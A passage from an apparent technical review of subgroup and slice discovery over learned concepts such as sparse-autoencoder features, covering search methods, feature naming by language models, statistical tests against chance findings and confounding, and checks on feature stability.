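| Strength of "surprise" | Headlines | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,600 | 4,760 | 0.50 |
| above 0, up to 1 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 |
| above 1, up to 2 | 150 | 93 | 0.62 |
| above 2, up to 3 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 |
| above 3 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

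The simplest cut-off is zero, which selects all 400 headlines where the feature is active. But in an SAE that keeps only the k largest scores, a feature can be inactive just because others scored higher. A cut-off of zero on the "surprise" feature might therefore miss a mildly surprising headline about a politician, a dog and a video. Weak activations may also mean little. Here, the 150 headlines with the weakest activations have the same success rate as headlines in general.

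Cutting at a percentile fixes the coverage in advance, much like the one-standard-deviation cut that Arab and colleagues used. The top 1% is the 100 headlines with a strength above 2. In such a sparse column, every percentile up to the 96th is zero, so a cut at any of them, such as the median, just selects all the active headlines. For new data, the analyst should keep the threshold of 2.

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 most surprising headlines also mention an animal, and that 32 of these succeeded.

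| Selector | Headlines | Success rate | Quality (α = 0.5) | Quality (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprise is active | 400 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| surprise is above 2 | 100 | 0.72 | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| surprise is above 2 and the headline mentions an animal | 40 | 0.80 | 0.019 | 0.0012 |

The cut-off at 2 ranks first when α = 0.5, and the cut-off at zero ranks first when α = 1. The conjunction ranks first only if α is below about 0.34. An analyst who follows the advice of Yang and colleagues would choose a minimum size instead. A minimum of 40 headlines would select the conjunction, 100 the cut-off at 2, and 400 the cut-off at zero. The first two rows describe the same concept, so fixing the cut-off before the search partly determines the trade-off between size and deviation.

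A search can also choose both ends of an interval. "Surprise is above 1 and at most 3" covers 230 headlines with a success rate of 0.68 and scores 0.028 at α = 0.5, more than any selector in the table. Dividing the column into fixed bins is a compromise, because a search that allows only one bin per column cannot join neighbouring bins. The best single bin, from 2 to 3, scores 0.027.

This freedom makes overfitting easier. The upper limit of 3 excludes 20 headlines, of which 8 succeeded, where 10 would be expected at the overall rate. A difference of two headlines is weak evidence that extreme surprise puts readers off.

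*Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (Bach, 2024) measured both effects on 27 ordinary tables with yes-or-no targets. Two algorithms that exhaustively searched binned columns found worse subgroups on average than beam search, which could place its limits at any value. But their quality scores, scaled so that a perfect subgroup gets 1, fell by only about 0.04 from training to test data, compared with 0.095 for beam search.

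### Learning the limits by gradient descent

Because a hard cut-off has no useful gradient, SyFlow, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, replaces it with a soft condition. Xu and Vreeken use the same form in their newer method:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-a)/t} + e^{-(b-x)/t}}$$

Here $x$ is an item's value, $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the interval, and the temperature $t$ controls how gradually membership changes near them. For an interval from 1 to 3, the formula gives these memberships:

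| Strength | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training starts with a high temperature, so that many items influence where the limits move. It then lowers the temperature until almost every membership is close to 0 or 1, so the final rule can be read as an ordinary interval.

To join conditions with "and", the method takes a weighted harmonic mean of their memberships:

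$$\hat{s}(x) = \frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j / \hat{\pi}_j(x)}$$

With equal weights, memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5, so one failed condition is enough to keep an item mostly out of the subgroup. Gradient descent learns both the weights and the limits, and a weight of zero removes a column from the rule.

This "and" becomes weaker as the number of columns grows. If 99 equally weighted conditions have a membership of 1 and one has a membership of 0.01, the result is 0.50. Lowering the temperature corrects this by pushing the failed condition's membership towards zero. But on an SAE dictionary with thousands of features, the rule might behave quite unlike a conjunction early in training, when its columns are still being selected.

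Two methods from 2026 apply soft rules to other kinds of target. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* handles the time until an event, such as death or finding a job, even when the event had not happened by the end of the study. It first estimates a survival curve for each person with a random forest. It then searches for a rule whose members' curves lie far from the population's curve, using a size term like the one in the quality function.

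On synthetic tables with a planted rule, it recovered the right members with an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.55 for the next best method. On 13 real tables, it had the best average rank among four methods on each of three scores. Its lead was large on the score it optimises (an average rank of 1.38 against 2.27) but small on the log-rank statistic, which its competitors optimise (2.04 against 2.19). The researchers applied it to gene measurements from two groups of cancer patients. They name images as future work.

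Xu and Vreeken's method, which compares two populations, has the objective

$$G(s) \cdot E(s) - \lambda\, C(s)$$

where $G$ rewards covering many members of both populations and $E$ measures how far their outcomes differ within the subgroup. The penalty $C$ is high if other columns still predict the outcome there. Without it, a difference between men and women in a subgroup might arise only because the men were older. In a partly simulated benchmark on treatment effects, removing this penalty more than doubled the error of the estimated effects, from 1.73 to 3.77. All the reported tests used tables.

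### What exact search adds

Beam search and gradient descent can both miss the best rule. Bach therefore also wrote subgroup discovery as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, with variables for each column's limits and each item's membership, and passed it to a general-purpose solver. Given enough time, the solver finds the best rule and proves that no other scores higher.

The solver finished within its limit of 2,048 seconds in 67% of runs, and in every run on 17 of the 27 datasets. On those 17, beam search came very close to the proven optimum. Across all datasets, beam search took 30 seconds on average and the solver took 849. On test data, the median result from beam search was slightly better than the solver's, because the solver's rules overfitted more.

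In these experiments, exact search was useful mainly as evidence that the less compute-intensive method works well. The solver also accepts new constraints without a new algorithm, which could help an analyst who wants to exclude certain combinations of concepts. But the experiments used tables with fewer than 10,000 rows and at most 168 columns, while the SAE table for speeches in Congress has about 114,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

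To find good subgroups at any minimum size, Yang and colleagues instead fit a decision tree that divides the data into regions with roughly uniform outcomes. Their algorithm starts with all the regions and repeatedly adds or removes the region that most increases the deviation, while keeping the subgroup at or above the minimum size. It can also include only part of one region. The selection is not guaranteed to be optimal, since even choosing among whole regions is computationally hard in the worst case.

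They tested five methods, including SyFlow, on 19 tables with numeric targets at five minimum subgroup sizes. Their method won 78 of the 95 comparisons. The setup partly explains this margin, because the other methods kept the same settings at every minimum size and scored zero when they returned no subgroup large enough. But using the regions to refine the other methods' subgroups usually improved them on test data, which is better evidence for the approach.

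The resulting descriptions join several rules with "or", which suits a general concept with several specific forms, such as "tennis racket or tennis court". A union of many regions defined by learned features would be much harder to read.

### Short rules that say different things

Adding conditions to a description brings diminishing returns. Bach limited descriptions to between one and five columns and found that a single column gave more than half the quality that the same method reached with all columns. Adding a second column usually brought the largest improvement. On test data, nearly all the methods barely improved beyond two columns.

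Errors in learned concepts are another reason to keep rules short. Suppose 70% of the items selected by each of two SAE features show the intended concept. If the errors are independent, only 49% of the items selected by both features show both concepts. With three such features, the figure falls to 34%.

Superfluous conditions can also make a rule look more specific than the evidence allows. In unemployment data, the survival method's rule for people who took a long time to find work had conditions on age, previous wage, length of employment and two measures of benefits. A competing method's rule had one condition, that they had unemployment insurance. The researchers offer an optional pruning step that repeatedly removes the condition whose absence changes the membership least, and stops when the shortened rule no longer selects sufficiently similar people.

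*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), a tool for exploring subgroups, instead scores each conjunction by dividing its outcome rate by the highest rate among the shorter rules it contains, including the empty rule that covers the whole dataset. In the headline example, suppose headlines mentioning an animal succeed 55% of the time. The highest rate among the shorter rules is 0.72. The conjunction scores 0.80/0.72 = 1.11, so both conditions contribute. A score of 1 or less would mean a shorter rule does at least as well.

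A list of short rules can still be repetitive. For example, all ten of Arab and colleagues' subgroups included "latent 40 is low". One remedy is to remove each subgroup's members before searching for the next subgroup. Xu and Vreeken suggest this for their method, which otherwise returns only one subgroup. However, someone who belongs to two interesting subgroups can then count towards only one.

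The survival method keeps everyone in the data and gives each new rule a bonus if its members' outcomes differ from those of earlier subgroups. This encourages subgroups with different outcomes rather than different members. If two separate groups of patients both die early, the second would get little bonus, even if the groups had different diseases.

Sivaraman and colleagues leave the decision to the analyst. Their tool draws a map of the dataset, marks which items each chosen subgroup covers, and shows where the subgroups overlap. In interviews and a study with 13 data scientists, they found that people wanted help choosing a varied set of subgroups to present as well as finding the highest-scoring ones.

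Redundant descriptions can be useful when the analyst asks for them. Bach searched for alternative descriptions that cover nearly the same items as a given subgroup but use different columns. With learned concepts, such a search could expose a misleading concept name. If "pneumonia is visible" and "a metal token is visible" select almost the same X-rays, an analyst should check the token concept before reporting the pneumonia one. Beam search again did about as well as the solver. The match with the original subgroup got worse with each further alternative and with stricter limits on reusing columns.

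### Joining learned concepts with "and"

Most methods for images and text do not search for conjunctions of SAE features or predicates. HypotheSAEs and the logistic regression over predicates use weighted sums, the butterfly study and X-Cluster consider one feature or criterion at a time, and ConceptScope uses fixed combinations. Arab and colleagues did search for conjunctions, but over the latent variables of a VAE.

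A weighted sum can predict well without describing a group. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 10% of X-rays with a pacemaker and 10% of those taken with the patient lying down, but on 50% of those with both. A weighted sum without an interaction term cannot represent this jump separately. A high total also does not show which concepts are present, whereas the selector "pacemaker and lying down" does.

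One obstacle is the number of possible conjunctions. If "active" is the only selector for each of 4,096 dictionary features, there are 8.4 million pairs and about 11 billion triples. Sivaraman and colleagues developed an algorithm that would suit a sparse table. It samples some rows, 100 by default, and for each one runs a beam search that considers only rules the row satisfies. A text with at most 32 active features satisfies at most 496 pairs and 4,960 triples.

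The sample also has to include a member of the subgroup. For a subgroup that covers 1% of the data, 100 random rows will include at least one member only 63% of the time. Sampling only from rows with the outcome of interest raises this chance if the outcome is more common in the subgroup. If a model errs on 10% of all items and on 60% of this subgroup, the subgroup accounts for 6% of the errors, and a sample of 100 errors will almost certainly include a member.

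Sivaraman and colleagues tested the algorithm on two ordinary tables and on 200,000 Yelp reviews, represented by 2,000 features made from groups of words. On the reviews, it was up to 100 times faster than an exhaustive search for rules with up to three conditions. Although word groups differ from SAE features, the tables are similar in size, so computing time alone no longer seems a good reason to avoid conjunctions.

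Low coverage is harder to fix, because two rare features seldom occur together unless they are related. The invented example avoids this problem only because 40% of its most surprising headlines mention an animal. Subgroups are larger when the search joins general concepts from a small dictionary, or broad predicates.

When a selector combines two concepts with "and", an image can match even if the concepts describe different objects. A photograph that matches "bicycle and red" may show a red bicycle or a bicycle next to a red car. In a table with one value per concept and image, both photographs have the same values for "bicycle" and "red". To distinguish them, the search would need a table with one row per object or patch, or rules that can require two properties of the same object.

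### Finding where a model fails

Slice discovery is subgroup discovery with a model's error as the target variable. The target is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average over a subgroup is the subgroup's error rate. The same approach can show where one model is less reliable than another. Xu and Vreeken compared two classifiers that predict income from census records. For people with no doctorate and capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time, while gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was wrong 3% of the time.

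The census table already had named columns, as did the data for early tools such as Slice Finder (2019). Domino (2022), an influential method for images, represents each image with a model trained on images and text. It clusters the images using these representations and the classifier's labels and predictions, then describes the clusters using the model's shared space for images and text.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) applies a simplified version of Domino to medical images. It leaves out the true labels, so that a hospital could group new images before anyone has diagnosed them. For an image with representation $z$ and prediction $\hat{y}$, the clustering favours the group $s$ with a high value of

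$$P(s)\,P(z \mid s)\,P(\hat{y} \mid s)^{\gamma}$$

A larger γ gives the classifier's prediction more influence. The researchers always formed 15 groups and raised γ as far as they could before the groups became much less coherent.

The first test used chest X-rays with two artificial marks added, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Both marks were more common in images with the disease, so a classifier could use them as shortcuts. Comparing images with and without the lines missed the larger differences that the tag caused. The clustering was not told which images had marks, but its purest groups reproduced the accuracies of the four true combinations of tag and lines.

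On X-rays without added marks, the classifier had to detect an enlarged heart. Its accuracy was around 90% on most groups, but the method consistently found some where it was below 60%. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses revealed no group with accuracy that low. In a collection of skin lesions, accuracy was only 5% on one group of 738 test images.

The skin result is less surprising given how the group was formed. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. If it had called every lesion in the group malignant, its accuracy would have been 2.3%. The clustering gave the classifier's predictions a high weight, γ = 50, which may be why it grouped these false positives together. Groupings by recorded attributes did not use the predictions. The groups did correspond to visible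 properties such as the colour and size of the lesion, but grouping by those properties alone did not reproduce the low accuracy. It is not yet known what else, if anything, the 738 images have in common.

Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, produce rules instead of unnamed clusters. They turn each image into a list of facts about its objects, treat the images the model got wrong as examples to explain, and give both to programs that learn logical rules. One rule, learned from computer-generated scenes of randomly placed vehicles, marks an image as difficult if it contains a utility bike that faces north. Both properties must belong to the same vehicle, so an image with a utility bike facing south and a car facing north does not match.

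The researchers had planted the slices by making certain vehicles rare in the training data and assigning similar-looking vehicles to different classes. In the artificial scenes, the model initially recognised 80% of "urban bicycles", the class that included the utility bike. Adding 500 images that matched the rules for this slice, along with images for three other slices, raised this to 94%, and a second round raised it to 98%.

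They repeated the experiment on photographs of 11 kinds of vehicle from ImageNet. GPT-4.1 listed attributes such as colour, orientation and background, and people corrected the lists. Only the slowest of the three rule-learning programs produced rules that identified all four rare vehicles, including the tandem bicycle. After the researchers added 1,866 photographs of these vehicles and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 80.32% to 90.55%.

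These results show that the rules can guide a repair, but the test was easier than a real search. The right answer, the vehicle's type, was already one of the listed attributes, and the rules chosen for ImageNet had only this one condition. Collevati and colleagues also used the same validation images to find the rules and to measure the improvement. Since the new photographs gave every kind of vehicle equal numbers, anyone could have made the same repair by counting the training images.

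A language model can also propose the attributes. *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that captions the images, has a language model organise the captions into a structure of subpopulations, and uses the subpopulations as possible slices. On ImageNet, it identified more consistent topics than earlier methods, with "a higher model error rate of 3.95%". This probably means 3.95 percentage points higher than on the slices those methods found, since an error rate below 4% would be low for ImageNet. Luo and colleagues also used the subpopulations to improve classifiers on three image datasets with known biases, raising accuracy on the worst group by an average of 3.3% over previous methods.

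## Naming the subgroup and testing that its difference is real

A search over an SAE's dictionary might find that headlines with "feature 112 above 2" succeed unusually often. To make this useful, an analyst has to name the feature and check that the name fits. The analyst also has to check the difference in success, which may come from chance, some other property of the headlines, or mistakes by the model that judges them.

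### From examples to a name

HypotheSAEs has a language model propose several names for a feature by contrasting texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly. It keeps the name with the highest fidelity, which is the F1 score for how well the name agrees with the feature on new texts.

The choice of name affects the results. Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the 20 best names explained 76% of the variation in ratings on held-out reviews, and the 20 worst explained 61%. For one feature, a name about billing and refund disputes explained 10% of the variation by itself, while a vaguer name about managers trying to respond to a problem explained 0.3%.

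They also tried different prompts on 100 features. Giving the model separate lists of strong and weak examples raised F1 by 0.06 over giving it one list sorted by strength. Twenty examples did better than ten, but fifty brought no further improvement. The choice of examples also affects how specific the name is. For a feature that responds to European leaders in general, the strongest tenth of Wikipedia examples could produce the name "articles about Napoleon", so the researchers drew examples from the strongest fifth instead.

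Some pretrained SAEs come with names for their features, but those names describe someone else's texts. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Jacob Carlson of Harvard University recommends writing new names from the analyst's own texts and scoring them on held-out texts. The same score can be used to test names written by people, who may see the result they hoped for in a handful of examples.

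For a VAE trained on images, the alternative is latent traversal, which changes one latent variable, holds the others fixed and decodes the results into images. Arab and colleagues named their latent variables this way, from decoded faces. A comparison of real photographs can't hold the other variables fixed. If most long-haired people in a collection are women, a language model comparing the photographs may produce the name "women", while the decoded faces may show only the hair changing. But decoded images don't show how many real photographs fit the name, so an analyst should still measure the name's fidelity on photographs in the usual way.

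### How far a name can depart from its feature

A feature may predict the target well while its name does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this gap. Let Z be 1 for items on which the feature is active and 0 for the rest, and let Ẑ be 1 for items of which the name is true. For a target variable Y between 0 and 1, the separation score is

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

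and S(Ẑ) has the same definition with Ẑ in place of Z. The two scores satisfy

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the fraction of items fitting the name that also activate the feature. Recall is the fraction of items activating the feature that also fit the name. The denominator is close to 1 because most features and concepts are rare.

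In an invented set of 1,000 headlines, the feature is active on 100, the name is true of 100, and both hold for 80. Precision and recall are both 0.8, so the bound is 0.2/0.9, or 0.222.

| | Success rate inside the group | Success rate outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.160 |
| Name, if its errors are unrelated to success | 0.608 | 0.484 | 0.124 |
| Name, if its errors are the worst possible | 0.440 | 0.502 | −0.062 |

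In the worst case, the 20 headlines that the name misses all succeeded, and the 20 that it wrongly includes all failed. Exchanging them lowers the success rate inside the group by 20 percentage points and raises the rate outside by 2.2 points. The difference between the two rates therefore changes by 22.2 points, exactly the bound, whose denominator accounts for the change outside the group. The difference for the named group now has the opposite sign from the difference for the feature's group.

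With a denominator near 1, the bound guarantees a predictive name for a feature with a separation of 0.16 only if precision and recall both exceed about 0.84. The significant names on the Headlines dataset had separations between 0.09 and 0.26. For features in that range, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.74 as separation increases. Even the best names for the restaurant features had a median F1 of only 0.79, so the bound often guarantees nothing at these effect sizes. It is more helpful for large differences. The name about food poisoning had a separation of 2.32 stars, or 0.58 with the five-star scale converted to run from 0 to 1. For a feature with that separation, precision and recall would only need to be just above 0.42.

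The published fidelity scores also can't be used directly in the formula. Movva and colleagues computed F1 on equal numbers of strongly and weakly activating texts, whereas the bound requires precision over the whole collection. Suppose a feature is active on 3% of texts, and its name is true of 80% of those and 5% of the others. In a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the precision is 0.94. In the whole collection it is 0.33, because inactive texts are much more common.

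The bound gives a reason to pursue fidelity, but an analyst can measure the name's separation directly on new items instead of inferring it from the feature's separation. If the errors in the example had been unrelated to success, the remaining separation would have been 0.124, which a large enough test would detect.

### Differences that arise by chance

A subgroup can be well named even if its difference is due to chance. Suppose 50% of all headlines succeed, and a search compares 1,000 independent subgroups of 50 headlines each, none of them related to success. The best subgroup will typically have a success rate of about 72% by chance. Its name could have perfect fidelity, and people would probably think of a reason why such headlines do well.

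On new headlines, this subgroup's success rate would on average return to 50%, revealing the mistake. An analyst should therefore search for subgroups in one part of the data and test them on another. Movva and colleagues tested their subgroup names on at least 4,400 held-out items per dataset. They also had to keep copies of the same text from appearing in both parts. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment would have put identical headlines in both parts. For the same reason, they kept all excerpts from one speech in the same part.

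Testing many names can produce false positives even on held-out data. If 20 independent tests each use the usual 5% threshold and none of the names has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

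Dividing the threshold by 20 is enough only because the researchers didn't use the held-out data to choose the 20 names. The two SAEs for Headlines had 288 features together. If the researchers had searched and tested on the same data, they would have had to divide by at least 288, giving a threshold of 0.00017 or lower.

### Thousands of concepts and a few hundred texts

Many surveys and experiments have too few responses to spare a large held-out set, and Carlson addresses this case. A typical experiment might give half of a few hundred participants some information and then ask everyone an open question. The researcher wants to know which concepts the information made more or less common in the answers. Whether a participant received the information serves as the target variable, because a concept is more common in one group exactly when that group makes up a larger share of the texts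 with the concept than of the texts without it.

The candidate concepts come from an SAE that other researchers trained on the internal representations of a Gemma language model. A concept counts as present if its feature is active on any token of the answer. Carlson ignores the strength of the activation because what it measures is not well understood. This gives about 10,000 yes-or-no columns, though several thousand may be empty in a given dataset. The columns existed before the experiment, so the researcher cannot have shaped them to fit the results.

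Testing each column at the 5% level would produce too many false discoveries. If the information really affects 100 of the 10,000 concepts and the tests detect all of them, they will also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the discoveries will be false. Allowing no false discoveries at all may hide real ones. Carlson instead limits the chance of k or more false discoveries to 5%, with k chosen beforehand by the researcher. With k = 1, this is the same goal as the Bonferroni correction.

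The procedure sets its cut-off by simulation:

1. For each concept, compute a test statistic for the difference between the groups.
2. Draw one random number from a standard Gaussian for each text. For every concept, multiply each text's deviation from the average by that text's number, then add up the results. This simulates chance differences.
3. Record the k-th largest simulated difference across all the concepts, ignoring signs.
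4. Repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off. Every concept whose real statistic exceeds it is a discovery.
5. If there are at least k discoveries, use them to recalculate a lower cut-off for the remaining concepts, and repeat until no more pass.

If no concept had a real effect, k or more statistics would exceed the first cut-off in about 5% of experiments. The simulation uses the same random number for a given text across all concepts, so it preserves the correlations between concepts. The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible pattern of correlation, so it can be stricter than necessary.

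Carlson proves that the method works in large samples even when there are far more concepts than texts, but only if k stays small. One term in the theory grows with the eighth power of k, so doubling k multiplies it by 256. To check whether k is small enough, a researcher can randomly assign participants to imaginary groups and run the procedure. Any discovery it makes is then false, so if it makes many relative to k, the guarantee has failed. In one of the reanalysed experiments, the guarantee failed only after k passed 1,700.

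### Four experiments reanalysed

Carlson applied the method to four experiments that economists had already published.

| Experiment | Texts | Concepts tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Explaining why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
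| Writing an email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, by Andre and colleagues, some Americans read that spending held back during the pandemic had caused inflation. The next day, they explained inflation in their own words. The researchers had coded 16 themes by hand and found that the pent-up demand theme rose by 37.8 percentage points while the energy crisis theme fell by 7.9 points. The automatic method also found a large rise in words about consumers, demand and spending. It found fewer mentions of the war in Ukraine and of international actors, but no decline in any specific energy concept. Carlson suggests that the explanation moved people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. The method also found more mentions of greed and of President Biden taking office, which the 16 themes had missed. The simulated cut-off at k = 1 gave 106 discoveries,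 while a Bonferroni correction would have given 97.

The second experiment compared people who read an article about inflation with people who read about tourist attractions in Miami. With k = 1, the three discoveries were useless, and one was just the word "a" or "an" before "result". With k = 5, the method recovered the original findings about supply and demand and added one about labour shortages.

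Bursztyn and colleagues showed participants a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. One version mentioned that the person had first read an article supporting the campaign. All five discoveries at k = 1 concerned citing or reading the article. At k = 5, the method also found increases of nearly 10 points in mentions of academic credentials and just over 7 points in mentions of being persuaded. Bursztyn and colleagues had run further experiments to examine these two explanations.

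In Noy and Zhang's experiment, access to ChatGPT raised the quality of professional writing. In the reanalysed emails, writers more often said they hoped the email found the reader well and offered reassurance, and they used fewer exclamation marks and informal words.

Recovering known results is good evidence that the method works, but the new findings have less support because no independent experiment has tested them yet. A larger k is more useful when there are many discoveries. Four false discoveries among 162 would be 2.5%, but four among 15 would be 27%, and the method doesn't show which ones are false. Many of the discoveries also overlap, so the 162 represent a smaller number of separate ideas.

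A more serious gap is that the guarantee covers the numbered features but not their names. Carlson had one language model write the names and another apply them to between 10% and 20% of the texts, which the main test had not used. A name counted as good if it agreed with its feature on more than 75% of these texts. In an experiment with two equal groups, if a name disagrees with its feature on 25% of texts, the difference between groups for the name could depart from the difference for the feature by up to 50 points. The largest difference at k = 1 in the police experiment was only 14.8 points, so an error of that size could exceed the difference being measured.

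Accuracy is also a poor score for rare features. If a feature is active on 3% of texts, a name that fits none of the texts is still 97% accurate. Carlson defines precision and recall, which would reveal this problem, but reports accuracy. The email experiment left only about 35 emails for scoring names, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

HypotheSAEs avoids the gap by testing the names themselves, but this requires a larger held-out set. An analyst with enough texts could use both methods and report only the concepts whose names also show the difference on new texts. The guarantee is also limited to single concepts. Extending it to pairs of the 5,420 concepts in the first experiment would require 14.7 million tests.

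### Small subgroups

Of the previous section's invented headlines, 40 were very surprising and mentioned an animal, and 32 of those succeeded. That is a success rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. The rate for all very surprising headlines, 72%, lies inside this interval, so these data do not show that mentioning an animal matters. If a search had picked out this subgroup from many others, the interval would also be too narrow.

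Held-out data remove the bias that comes from picking the best-looking subgroup, but not the random variation due to its small size. Yang and colleagues measured this variation for subgroups that five search algorithms had found in tabular data. They resampled each dataset 300 times and recalculated how far the subgroup's target values departed from those of the whole dataset. The results varied far more for subgroups with fewer than 50 training items than for larger ones. For small subgroups, the held-out estimates varied about as much as the training estimates, and sometimes more, because the held-out part usually contained even fewer members.

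The figure of 50 is not a general rule, because Yang and colleagues were estimating the whole distribution of a numeric target, which takes more data than estimating one average or share. Large subgroups can also do poorly on new data. In one of their tests, each subgroup had to cover at least 5% of the training data, yet one algorithm's subgroups averaged −0.458 on held-out data from the SkillCraft table. A negative score means that the distribution learned from the subgroup described its new members worse than the distribution for the whole table did.

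### Differences within groups

A difference can be large, stable and correctly named, and still come from something else. Suppose a diagnostic model makes these errors on X-rays from two hospitals:

| | Images with a pacemaker | Errors | Images without | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 (25%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Hospital B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Both | 500 | 105 (21%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

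Overall, the error rate is 7 points higher on images with a pacemaker, but within each hospital it is 5 points lower. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because Hospital A has harder images and most of the pacemakers. More data from the same hospitals would only make the misleading overall difference more statistically significant.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* gives an example from US politics. Mentions of national parks predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, even though parks are not an inherently partisan subject. A variable such as state or hospital is called a covariate, and the groups it defines are called strata.

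The paper describes two ways to take strata into account when selecting SAE features. Demeaning subtracts each stratum's average from both the feature and the target. In the X-ray example, it removes the difference between the hospitals and leaves the 5-point reduction. The method can also give extra weight to rare strata so that common ones don't dominate the selection. Demeaning assumes that a feature affects the target in the same direction in every stratum. If pacemakers raised the error rate in one hospital and lowered it in the other, the two effects could cancel. The second way adds a column, called an interaction, for each combination of a feature and a stratum, so that a feature can be selected for its effect in just one stratum.

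The researchers tested both on summaries of bills in the US Congress with planted differences. In one test, the differences concerned social-policy topics that were rare in one of the two collections, and the covariates marked those topics. In the other, the differences changed direction in 2011, and the covariate was the time period. The scores are the average F1 between the true and proposed descriptions.

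| Method | Rare topics | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection, as in HypotheSAEs | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Demeaning with extra weight for rare strata | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interactions | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Language model given examples of the true difference | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Each method worked only on the problem it was designed for. Interactions did poorly on rare topics, probably because combining a rare feature with a rare stratum gives a column of almost all zeros. The first comparison somewhat favors demeaning, since ordinary selection used no information about which topics mattered.

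On real data, the researchers asked two experts per dataset to rate the hypotheses that only one of the methods had found. For transcripts of mathematics lessons, the target was how well teachers dealt with pupils' errors, and the covariate was how much of the lesson was spent managing behaviour. Ordinary selection produced hypotheses about collecting items and enforcing compliance, while demeaning produced one about getting pupils in small groups to explain concepts to each other. Across this dataset and the speeches in Congress, experts rated the helpfulness of the hypotheses from demeaning at 3.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.50 for those from ordinary selection. This is weak evidence because there were only five hypotheses from each method.

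Carlson makes a similar adjustment by including control variables in a separate regression for each concept. In a subgroup search, the simplest check is to calculate the difference within each stratum, as in the X-ray table. None of these methods can correct for an unrecorded covariate, and very fine strata may contain too few items to compare.

### Errors by the judging model

Most of these tests rely on a language model to decide which items fit a name. When Movva and colleagues replaced the features for restaurant reviews with a model's judgements of whether each review fit the features' names, the share of variation in ratings that was explained fell by 6 percentage points. They could not tell whether the names were inaccurate, the model had misapplied them, or a yes-or-no answer was too crude for a property that varies by degree. Carlson points out that a judge's mistakes make a name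 look worse than it would with the best possible judge, so a low score does not prove that a name is wrong.

Random mistakes by the judge make real differences look smaller, especially for rare concepts. Suppose 3% of texts have a property, and the judge recognises 90% of them but also wrongly accepts 3% of the other texts. Fewer than half of the accepted texts then have the property. If the mistakes are unrelated to the target, a true separation of 0.16 will appear to be less than 0.08.

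A judge's mistakes can create a false difference if they are related to the target. For example, a judge might decide that any angry restaurant review "mentions rude staff", even if the customer complained only about the food. This can happen even if the judge never sees the star rating, because the anger is in the text. "Mentions rude staff" would then predict low ratings even if rude staff had no effect on them. Neither held-out reviews nor a Bonferroni correction would catch the error, since the same judge would make the same mistake each time. In HypotheSAEs, GPT-4o-mini both helps to choose the name and applies it in the final test, so choosing a name with high fidelity may not reveal the problem either.

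The remedy is for people to label a random sample of the items, including ones the judge rejected. They should label high and low values of the target separately, because an overall error rate cannot show whether the mistakes favour one side. Carlson also cites statistical methods that correct estimates based on a model's predictions. These suit a small number of known concepts, so an analyst could apply them to the few names left at the end of a search.

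## Checking that the concept is in the data and not made by the method

A subgroup can pass a significance test on new data even if its concept arose by chance in one training run. Suppose a search over an SAE's features finds that headlines about celebrities' pets do well, and new headlines confirm it. Another SAE trained on the same headlines might have separate features for celebrities and pets, and a search over those might show that only pets matter. The first description would then be misleading, even though headlines about celebrities' pets really do well.

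Five checks can expose such accidents. As with a significance level, the analyst should decide beforehand what counts as failure.

### Retraining with another random seed

SAE training starts from random weights. If a feature reflects the data, it should return when training starts from different ones. But features have no fixed order, so feature 112 in one SAE may correspond to feature 4,051 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched them in three steps:

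1. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other. It is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.
2. Pair the features one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Do this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's.
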